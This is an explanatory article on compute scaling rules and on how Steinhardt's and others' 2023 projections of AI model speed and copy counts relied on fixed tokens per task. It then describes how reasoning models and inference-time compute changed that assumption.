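# How reasoning models and inference-time compute changed the assumptions behind 2023 projections of AI capability

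## What does it take to train a language model, and what does it take to run one?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. ChatGPT and its competitors all run on such models. A developer pays first to train the model, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then pays a very small amount each time somebody uses it.

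In 2023 several forecasters estimated how fast future models would work and how many copies a developer could run. They based these estimates on the relation between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gave the most detailed estimates in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023). Part of that relation stopped holding when developers began to release reasoning models, starting in September 2024. Developers train these models to write long intermediate work before answering. Two rules of arithmetic and one experimental finding are enough to understand both the projections and the change.

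### Counting the work

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.71 words per token. People usually round this to three quarters of a word.

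A language model stores what it has learnt in its parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its input. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. To produce one token, the model carries out a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text pass through layers of multiplication and addition to give probabilities for the next token. Each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. Running a finished model is called inference. The model needs a forward pass for the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, so a long question takes computation too.

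Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it adds a second step to the forward pass. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, and at every token compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. A backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, and the training program adjusts the parameters accordingly. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, explain why the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. It computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each set takes about as much work as a forward pass. Two FLOP forward and four backward make six per parameter per token. With D tokens of training text, the total training cost C is then:

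C ≈ 6ND

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues calculate the training compute by multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the finished model takes 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token. The computation used to train GPT-3 could therefore have run it for about 900 billion tokens, three times the length of its training text. The ratio is the same for any model that follows both rules, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D.

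Both rules are rough because they leave out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. The compute attention needs per token rises with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values the model carries for each token, and dropped it because it was small in the models they studied. In GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of at most 2,048 tokens, it comes to about 5 billion FLOP, or 1.4 per cent of the compute the parameters need. With a context of 128,000 tokens, attention in the same design would take about 300 billion FLOP per token, nearly as much as the parameters. Contexts that long are no longer unusual. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses that length as one of its standard cases for AI agents. Newer designs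 also differ from one another. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait before the first token grows with the square of the input's length in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and almost in proportion to it in Anthropic's Claude 5.

FLOP are also a poor guide to how long a model takes to run. A chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply by them, and when a model writes one token after another, the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack must read 500 gigabytes of parameters at each step whether it is serving one user or several hundred. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at around 870 simultaneous users. So 2N estimates costs fairly well for a busy provider but badly for a single user.

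### Active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to produce every token. Many later models use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few of them for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes this design in DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and a shared part of the network processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, on any given token. These are called its active parameters, and N in both rules is the number of active parameters.

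DeepSeek-V3 therefore uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, a fifth of GPT-3's figure, although it has almost four times as many parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model, before any later training, with Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. According to the report, DeepSeek-V3 did better on multilingual, coding and mathematical tests. This is the developer's own comparison, but DeepSeek kept the design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

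### What the training budget buys

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased model size, data or computation, so long as neither of the other two was in short supply, and the pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude. The equations for these curves, called scaling laws, are power laws: loss is proportional to N^−0.076 for model size, and to C^−0.05 for computation divided optimally between model size and data. These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5 per cent, and ten times the computation lowers it by about 11 per cent. The regularity mattered more to forecasters than the slope, because anyone with an estimate of future budgets could use it to estimate the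 loss of models that did not exist yet.

A projection of loss is more reliable than a prediction of any particular ability inferred from it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while loss can follow a smooth power law, performance on individual tasks may climb steadily, level off or even get worse with scale. Brown and colleagues had already seen a milder version in GPT-3, where gains were fairly smooth on many tasks but not on others.

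A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues strongly favored a bigger model. They estimated that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, so with ten times the computation, a developer would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice the text. Developers built models along these lines. By early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, but developers had still trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens.

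Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of a budget by three methods:

- They tracked the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of computation, which gave N growing as C^0.50.
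- They fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the model size within each, which gave C^0.49.
- They fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs, which gave C^0.46.

In each case the rest of the exponent goes to data, so model size and data should grow roughly in step. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as a training run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Many of their models were also far smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

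As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0, and did worse in only four subjects. Because it was a quarter of the size, it also needed only about a quarter as much computation to produce each token.

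The rule of thumb that survives from this work, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², and hence:

N ≈ √(C / 120)

Model size rises with the square root of training computation. A developer who uses a hundred times as much computation should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, and each token from that model will take ten times as much computation to produce. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.23 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundred times as much, for one with 10 billion. By this formula, the computation used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Steinhardt's projection uses the same square root to estimate how much computation future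 models would need to run.

The evidence for the rule is limited at large scale, where Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw signs of a bend in the curve, which would mean that the rule still recommends models that are too large for very big compute budgets.

The table applies the two rules to the models discussed so far. DeepSeek-V3's count of 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens comes from *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, and the short rule's estimate is one-eighth lower.

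| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining (6ND), FLOP | One token (2N), FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |

### Paying in advance

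In this picture, training determines a model's capability before release, and a larger training budget produces a more capable model. After that, generating each token takes 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, regardless of the question. A token in a mathematical proof takes the same arithmetic as a token in a shopping list, apart from the attention term, and a 500-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP whether or not it is correct. A user who wanted better answers needed a model trained with more compute, which under the Chinchilla rule would also be larger and so need more compute per token.

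Brown and colleagues argued that the cost of training GPT-3 should be spread over everything the model goes on to do. They estimated that generating 100 pages of output uses around 0.4 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs a few cents.

Developers had some room to use more computation in training so that the model would need less to run. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but this rule doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model. A company that expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, which takes more computation in training but less for each token afterward. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a 2023 estimate that developers can use at most about 16 times the training computation in this way, to get a model that needs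 about one-fifth as much computation to run. But developers make this choice before release. Afterward, the model's size fixes the computation per token, and the scaling laws described no way to improve its performance by using more.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's results improved with more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and with more time working on each question after training. Using more tokens on a task had become a way to increase capability.

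## How did the 2023 projections calculate speed and copies?

In June 2023, fifteen months before OpenAI announced o1, Steinhardt predicted what a large language model would be like in 2030. He expected this hypothetical model, which he called GPT2030, to outdo people at coding, hacking and mathematics. He also estimated that it would think five times as fast as a person, and that the computation used to train it would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years at a person's speed.

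Both figures are medians. His ranges, 0.5 to 20 times human speed and 0.4 million to 10 million years, run from his 25th to his 75th percentile. He thought these ranges were probably too narrow, because he had forecast only the mainline case.

### How fast a person thinks, and how fast a model writes

To compare a model's speed with a person's, Steinhardt needed a rate of human thought in words. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. Thought is harder to measure because people mostly think in flashes of a few words, not in complete sentences. Steinhardt took two estimates from Korba (2016): 380 words a minute counting only the words in those flashes, and about 4,200 after expanding them into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the rates fell between 300 and 400. At four tokens to three words, that is about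 500 tokens a minute.

A language model writes its reasoning out in sentences, so there is a case for comparing its speed with the expanded rate. People would then count as eleven times faster, and GPT2030 would work at slightly less than half human speed. Steinhardt also suspected that the conversion to tokens was off, and that two tokens per word might be more realistic. At two tokens per word, a person thinks at 760 tokens a minute, and every estimate of the model's speed relative to humans falls by a third.

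Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for Steinhardt. He asked each model to count up from 1, cut it off after a set number of tokens between 100 and 1,900, and timed it. He fitted a straight line to the times to separate the time per token from the fixed delay before a reply begins. In early April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. By the week before Steinhardt published, GPT-4 had sped up to about 720 tokens a minute.

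McKinney also timed Pythia, a family of open models, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, generated 31,809 tokens a minute, and the largest, with 12 billion, generated 1,801. Across the family, a model k times as large took about k^0.6 times as long per token.

Steinhardt forecast five times human speed by judgment, without a formula. He reasoned that developers would want models to write comfortably faster than people read, but would gain little in practice from going much beyond five times human speed. Larger models would be slower, while better chips and software would make them faster. After spending more than ten hours with the data on model sizes and chips, he wrote that he was very uncertain about the net effect.

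### Trading output for speed

The figure of 125 times human speed comes from a formula that Steinhardt had derived earlier, in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* There he asked how quickly a model could produce a single token if its operator was willing to use the hardware less efficiently.

A forward pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications that have to happen one after another, about two for each layer of the model. The operator can still split each multiplication across chips by cutting the matrix into square blocks and giving each chip one. But if the block or the batch of inputs multiplied by it is too small, the chip will spend most of its time fetching numbers from memory.

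Suppose the operator goes past this limit, and makes both the side of each block and the size of the batch k times smaller. The arithmetic for each chip is proportional to side × side × batch, so it falls by k³. But each chip now works at only 1/k of its capacity. It therefore finishes k³/k, or k², times sooner:

speed × k², total output ÷ k

Spreading the model over smaller blocks takes k² times as many chips, and each batch serves 1/k as many users, so one fast copy replaces k³ ordinary ones on the same hardware. With k = 5, GPT2030 would run at 25 times its normal speed, or 125 times human speed, and the chips would produce a fifth as many tokens in total. Steinhardt thought this rule would hold for speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, until memory and network delays interfered.

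To show how much faster models could run, he estimated that a large cluster of A100 chips could complete one forward pass of Chinchilla in about 0.7 milliseconds. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word.

### From a training budget to years of work

Training a model involves running many copies of it in parallel, so a developer that has just trained a model has the chips to run many copies of it. Anyone who knows how much compute the training used can estimate how many. Steinhardt called the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run the model the training overhang.

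He began with GPT-3. The computation used to train it could have run the model for about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, a model writes about 263 million tokens in a year. Dividing the first total by the second gives about 3,400 years of work at human speed, or enough for 3,400 copies to run for a year each.

These human-speed years count all 8,760 hours that a model can run in a year, including nights and weekends. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 1.8 million years for GPT2030 would equal nearly 8 million years of full-time employment.

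The size of the model, N, has no effect on the overhang, which depends only on the number of training tokens, D:

training overhang = C / 2N = 6ND / 2N = 3D

Increasing a model's size raises the compute needed to train it and to run it by the same proportion, so size does not affect the overhang. The overhang is one human-speed year for every 88 million tokens of training text. GPT-3 and Gopher were both trained on 300 billion tokens, so they have the same overhang even though Gopher is 60 per cent larger. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and has an overhang of about 16,000 human-speed years.

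Any estimate of how many copies a developer can run with its training compute therefore also implies how much data the model was trained on. To reach 1.8 million years, GPT2030 would need about 158 trillion training tokens, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3.

### Projecting to 2030

Steinhardt needed an estimate of training computation for 2030. In 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues had extrapolated from over 500 existing models to an estimate of 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected 2.3 × 10²⁷ by the start of 2031. Steinhardt used the geometric mean of the two central estimates, 1.0 × 10²⁸, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training computation.

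Under the Chinchilla rule, training data grows with the square root of the compute budget, and so does the overhang. A budget 33,000 times GPT-3's therefore raises the overhang by a factor of about 180, from 3,400 years to about 620,000.

GPT-3 was a poor starting point, though, because OpenAI had trained it before Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla rule. Steinhardt estimated that the best model for GPT-3's budget would have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much text, so the same computation would have run it for four times as long. Multiplying by four gives 2.5 million years, with a range of 0.8 to 9 million because the training budget is uncertain.

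As a check, applying N ≈ √(C / 120) directly to 10²⁸ FLOP gives a model with 9.1 trillion parameters and 183 trillion training tokens, and an overhang of 2.1 million years. These figures differ slightly from the earlier estimate because it used a factor of four, while this version of the rule gives about 3.4.

Such a model would be about 50 times the size of GPT-3. If the pattern in the Pythia models held at that scale, it would run about ten times slower than GPT-3 on the same hardware. The forecast of five times human speed therefore depends on large improvements in chips and software just to offset the model's larger size.

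Steinhardt then considered whether developers would have enough text. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated in 2022 that high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, would run out by 2026. If developers could use nothing else, their datasets would grow only eightfold by 2030, and the overhang would grow eightfold instead of 180-fold.

Developers might also generate text with models. Steinhardt gave the example of a model that writes 32 chains of thought for each problem, of which the developer keeps only some for training. He assumed that five in 32 would be worth keeping. Each one the model trains on then takes 32/5 forward passes to produce, plus a backward pass equivalent to two more, for a total of 8.4 instead of the usual 3. This raises the overhang from 3D to 8.4D, but the same compute budget now allows only a smaller model and less data, each by a factor of √2.8, or 1.7.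 Overall, the overhang rises by a factor of 1.7, from 180-fold growth to about 300-fold. Steinhardt already expected models to write out large amounts of reasoning, but only to make training data.

His own guess was that the overhang would grow between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100. He wrote that this yields around 1.8 million human-speed years, but 3,400 × 4 × 100 is 1.36 million. Getting 1.8 million would take a factor of about 130. He also put the lower end of his range at 400,000 years, although 12-fold growth would give only about 160,000. He had set the range by widening the earlier one, 0.8 to 9 million, by judgement. The gap between 1.4 and 1.8 million is small in a forecast that spans a factor of 25, but he used 1.8 million in the rest of the argument.

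### From years of work to copies at one time

The overhang is an amount of work, so calculating how many copies could run at once also requires knowing how long training took. A developer that trains the same model faster must have more chips, which can run more copies. Steinhardt assumed a training run of less than 1.2 years. Dividing 1.8 million years of work by 1.2 years gives at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

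He made a second estimate from the number of users. ChatGPT had 13 million active users a day in January 2023. If each requested a few minutes' worth of text, they were getting about 50,000 days of human-speed output every day. With twenty times as many users, still far fewer than Facebook's 2 billion, a provider would be running a million copies around the clock. This estimate doesn't depend on scaling laws or the amount of training data, so it is encouraging that it is close to the first.

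A developer could also run a model on more chips than it used for training. Steinhardt estimated that training GPT-4 used about 0.01 per cent of the world's computing resources, and thought that by 2030 a developer with a strong enough reason could increase the number of copies by another factor of ten.

His main claim was that GPT2030 could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, with 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed. His figure for the total computation is right, but finishing that quickly would take more chips than he allowed for. If a cluster took 1.2 years to train the model, it would also take about 1.2 years to generate the tokens for that work, whether it ran 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed. To finish in 2.4 months, a developer would need a cluster that could have trained the model in 2.4 months. The claim doesn't follow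 from the model's speed, but it is possible, because developers do train large models in a few months.

The fastest case originally contained a similar error. Steinhardt wrote that 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed could each do a year's work in three days. Running that many copies at that speed would have taken more computation than the developer had. Tom Davidson, who was working on his own forecasts, noticed the error, and Steinhardt corrected it. One copy at 125 times human speed replaces 125 copies at five times human speed, so 1.8 million copies become 14,400.

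People still reason this way. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes that a developer could use the resources that trained a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027.

### Why other forecasters expected more copies

Steinhardt's estimate was lower than those in two other forecasts from the same period. Both grew out of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the model's size on the human brain. *Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes the question as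 how much it would cost to train a model as big as a brain to do the hardest tasks people do.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, used Cotra's framework to estimate the number of copies. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and need 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, and he wrote that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Steinhardt reported this as 100 million, which understates the disagreement between their estimates.

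Most of the difference between 300 million years and 1.8 million comes from training compute, which is a hundred times larger in Karnofsky's calculation. Steinhardt's estimate grows with the square root of training compute, so with 10³⁰ FLOP he would have expected about 18 million years. The rest of the difference comes from the compute needed to run the model. Steinhardt assumed the model would grow along with training compute, and at 10³⁰ FLOP it would need over 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second of work at human speed. Karnofsky followed Cotra in basing the compute needed to run the model on the brain, so more training compute doesn't raise it.

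Steinhardt guessed that his estimate was lower mainly because of how he had treated the shortage of text, which is only partly right. If Karnofsky's model followed the 3D rule, its overhang would imply training on about 28 quadrillion tokens, 150 times what the Chinchilla rule gives for Steinhardt's budget and more text than anyone expected to have. But Steinhardt's adjustment for scarce data only lowered his estimate from 2.5 million years to 1.8 million, so nearly all of the gap was there before he made it.

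Davidson published his estimate in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post about the draft report he was writing for the funder Open Philanthropy. He expected that if nobody had trained human-level AI by around 2035, there would be enough computation to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models available. The rough calculation behind this uses the same square-root rule as Steinhardt's. With 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP of training computation, it gives about 42 million copies, each writing ten tokens a second for the four months that training is assumed to last, which amounts to 16 million human-speed years.

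At Steinhardt's budget of 10²⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives about 3 million years, close to the 2.5 million he had before adjusting for data, so the two methods nearly agree. Davidson has more copies because he considered a later date and a much larger budget. His calculation reaches 100 million copies only at about 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

| Estimate | Training, FLOP | One second of work at human speed, FLOP | Total work, human-speed years |
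|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10¹² | 3,400 |
| Steinhardt's GPT2030 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million |
| Davidson's rough calculation | 3.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 16 million |
| Karnofsky, after Cotra | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |

### What the forecasters held fixed

These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but they share three assumptions. The first is that a given model uses the same amount of computation for every token or every second of work. The second is that a given task takes a fixed number of tokens or seconds. The third is that a model gets its abilities from training, which in 2023 meant mostly pretraining.

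The assumption about compute per token was reasonable for the models of the time. Steinhardt left attention out of his analysis of the forward pass because, with a context of about 2,000 tokens, the matrix multiplications took 6 to 12 times as much compute as the next largest term.

The role of training is clearest in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which multiplied the physical computation in a training run by the quality of the algorithms and called the product effective compute. Every improvement in method counts as a reduction in the computation needed for training, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of these forecasts, found that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated progress in algorithms, which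 improved by 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent they had assumed. As an exception to his framework, Davidson allowed that developers might get more out of models that were not yet at human level by using large amounts of computation to run them.

It was the number of tokens in a piece of work that did most to hold the estimates of speed and copies together. If an average task takes τ tokens, then:

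tasks from the training overhang = 3D / τ

time for one task = τ / (tokens per minute)

computation for one task = 2Nτ

As long as the number of tokens per task (τ) stays the same, forecasters can leave it out and measure a model's working speed in tokens per minute. If a model starts to use ten times as many tokens per task, each task takes ten times as long and costs ten times as much, and the training overhang is enough for only a tenth as many tasks. This happens even if the model's size, training data and tokens per minute stay the same. GPT2030 would still write five times as fast as a person thinks, but it would finish its work at half a person's pace.

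Steinhardt knew that words per minute was a rough measure that could understate or overstate a model's speed. A model writes while it thinks, and some of what it writes, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to produce. But models were wordy, and used more words than a person to express the same thought. He thought developers could train them to be less wordy, but wasn't sure models could ever be as concise as human thought. He also expected GPT2030 to fail at some tasks that people find easy, so he preferred to call it a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar set of skills rather than a sped-up human.

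Steinhardt was also concerned about how long a model could keep working. The models of 2023 could write only a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and the quality fell, which is less than ten minutes of human thought at 500 tokens a minute. He expected reliability to improve, and guessed that GPT2030 would manage several days of human-speed work before someone had to reset or redirect it. He treated this as a limit on which jobs people could hand over to a model. In 2023 there was little reason to think it also limited the quality of the answers, because more tokens would not have helped a model that got stuck after a few thousand.

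## Did anyone in 2023 expect running time to substitute for training?

By 2021 researchers knew that a program could make up for less training by using more computation each time it ran. About seven weeks after Steinhardt published his forecast, two researchers estimated how far this tradeoff could go for language models. Forecasters knew about this work but left the tradeoff out of their headline figures.

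### A measurement from a board game

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect their own sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The program's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which follows promising lines of play and calls the network for every position it examines. Examining more positions takes more computation and generally produces a better move.

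Jones trained his networks with searches of 64 positions, then tested some of them with searches of 1 to 512. He found that a network with ten times as much training computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation at each move. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. He had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation during training, so it surprised him that one could so easily replace the other. He thought this was possible because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across every position that might arise.

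The gains from longer searches were also predictable. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's results and extrapolated it accurately to larger searches.

### Five ways to make the trade

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for the same trade in other kinds of model. They studied five techniques:

- Developers can train a smaller model on more text, as the first section described.
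- They can prune a model by removing its smallest weights, retraining what remains, and repeating this several times.
- A program can run a larger or smaller tree search. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiments.
- A model can answer the same question many times, after which some filter or test selects an answer. This is called repeated sampling.
- A model can write out a chain of thought before it answers.

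The table converts their estimates into multiples. Each row describes a change that leaves performance the same. They counted a trade only while it remained fairly efficient, and stopped where a further saving in one kind of compute required a proportional increase in the other that was more than six times as large.

| Technique | Computation to run | Computation to train | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
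| Smaller model, more text | 5 times less | 16 times more | Language |
| Pruning | about 10 times less | up to 10 times more | Images |
| Tree search, weak players | 40 times more | 10 times less | Hex |
| Tree search, strong players | 13 times more | 40 times less | Hex |
| Repeated sampling, few answers tested | 28 times more | 10 times less | Programming |
| Repeated sampling, every answer tested | 1 million times more | 1,000 times less | Programming |
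| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut the compute needed for either training or running by about a factor of 10, while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. On tasks that involve reasoning in steps, they thought developers might be able to cut training compute by a factor of 100 by raising running compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000. On some tasks, then, a developer could get GPT-4 to perform like a model trained with 100 times as much compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, leaving aside better algorithms.

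The savings don't simply multiply when a developer combines techniques. Training a smaller model and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one has less to gain from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save two or three orders of magnitude, and did not expect new techniques to raise this beyond three or four.

Repeated sampling helps much more when a computer can test every answer and failed attempts carry no penalty, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass certain tests. The model then needs only one correct answer among its attempts. If it can submit only ten answers, it has to filter its attempts, and more attempts eventually stop helping because the filter doesn't always pick the right ones. The estimate of a million attempts for a thousandfold saving is the weakest in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated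 to about twice the range of their data, which came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. The accuracy of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off even when any correct attempt counted.

They made no estimate for chain of thought, the technique reasoning models depend on, because in 2023 users mostly either asked for it or didn't, and there was little data on how performance changed with more of it. The closest evidence they found was for Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches through alternative chains of thought. Its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps it explored, much as accuracy did with tree search and repeated sampling.

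### Measuring improvements in training compute

In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues quantified the benefit of chain of thought in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance on a particular test as much as the improvement does. For example, an improvement with a gain of 5 helps as much as training with five times the compute.

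They worked entirely from other researchers' published results. For example, writing a chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more on two sets of math problems than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times the computation. The chain of thought therefore had a gain of about 9, and producing each answer with it took up to ten times as much computation.

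Two of their other examples use repeated sampling. In one, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical problem and a second model picked the most promising. Together they outperformed the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, for a gain of over 26, but took about 200 times as much computation to run. In the other, an AlphaCode model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts at each problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts, so a thousand times as many attempts gave a gain of over 100.

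In these examples, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes at most about 1.6 and 1.5 orders of magnitude of running compute, respectively. Both figures fit Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent papers, because Villalobos worked on both and both used the AlphaCode results.

The figure for chain of thought is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which makes the gain from more training look too small. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in newer models. They also warned that a high gain on a test can mean only that more training does little for that test, and that researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best.

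### How close Steinhardt came

Steinhardt could not have used either set of estimates, because both came out after his forecast. But he knew of systems that used a lot of computation to run. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* he supported his programming predictions with results from AlphaCode, which generates thousands of candidate programs for a problem, and Parsel, which searches through combinations of smaller pieces of code. He also listed better chains of thought among the easy improvements still available in mathematics. However, when he calculated how much work GPT2030 could do, he made no allowance for failed attempts or longer reasoning.

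He came closest in his upper estimate of the training overhang, where he counted the 32 chains of thought a model writes for each problem as part of the compute needed to produce data. A developer could also have a finished model write 32 chains for a user's question and give the user the answer that most of them reach.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 28 attempts through repeated sampling can replace ten times the training compute. If that holds, 32 attempts would make GPT2030 perform roughly as well as a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 10²⁸. But each answer would take 32 times as many tokens, so the 1.8 million human-speed years would produce only as many answers as about 56,000 years would with one attempt per answer.

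A tenfold gain in effective training compute would hardly have changed his predictions about skills, because the projection he used for training compute in 2030 already spanned a factor of almost 6,000. But 56,000 years of work is far below the bottom of his range, 400,000 years. Leaving out the trade between running time and training was therefore a reasonable simplification when forecasting models' skills, but a much more serious one when forecasting how much work they could do.

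### How much should a developer spend on each?

Cost was another reason to expect models to use little computation per answer, because a popular model is expensive to run in total even if each answer is cheap. Villalobos and Atkinson gave the example of a model of GPT-3's size serving 300 million people who each request 1,000 tokens a day. Running it for a year would take about ten times as much compute as training it. They expected developers to make their public models as cheap to run as possible, and to keep more expensive, more capable versions for themselves and a few customers, perhaps to speed up their own AI research. Instead, developers later released reasoning models to the public.

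In 2024 Epoch AI worked out how the trade between training and running compute affects the total compute a developer needs. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it for all its users. If training with ten times as much compute lets the developer run the model with a tenth as much at the same quality, it can use 10 zettaFLOP for each, for a total of 20 instead of 101.

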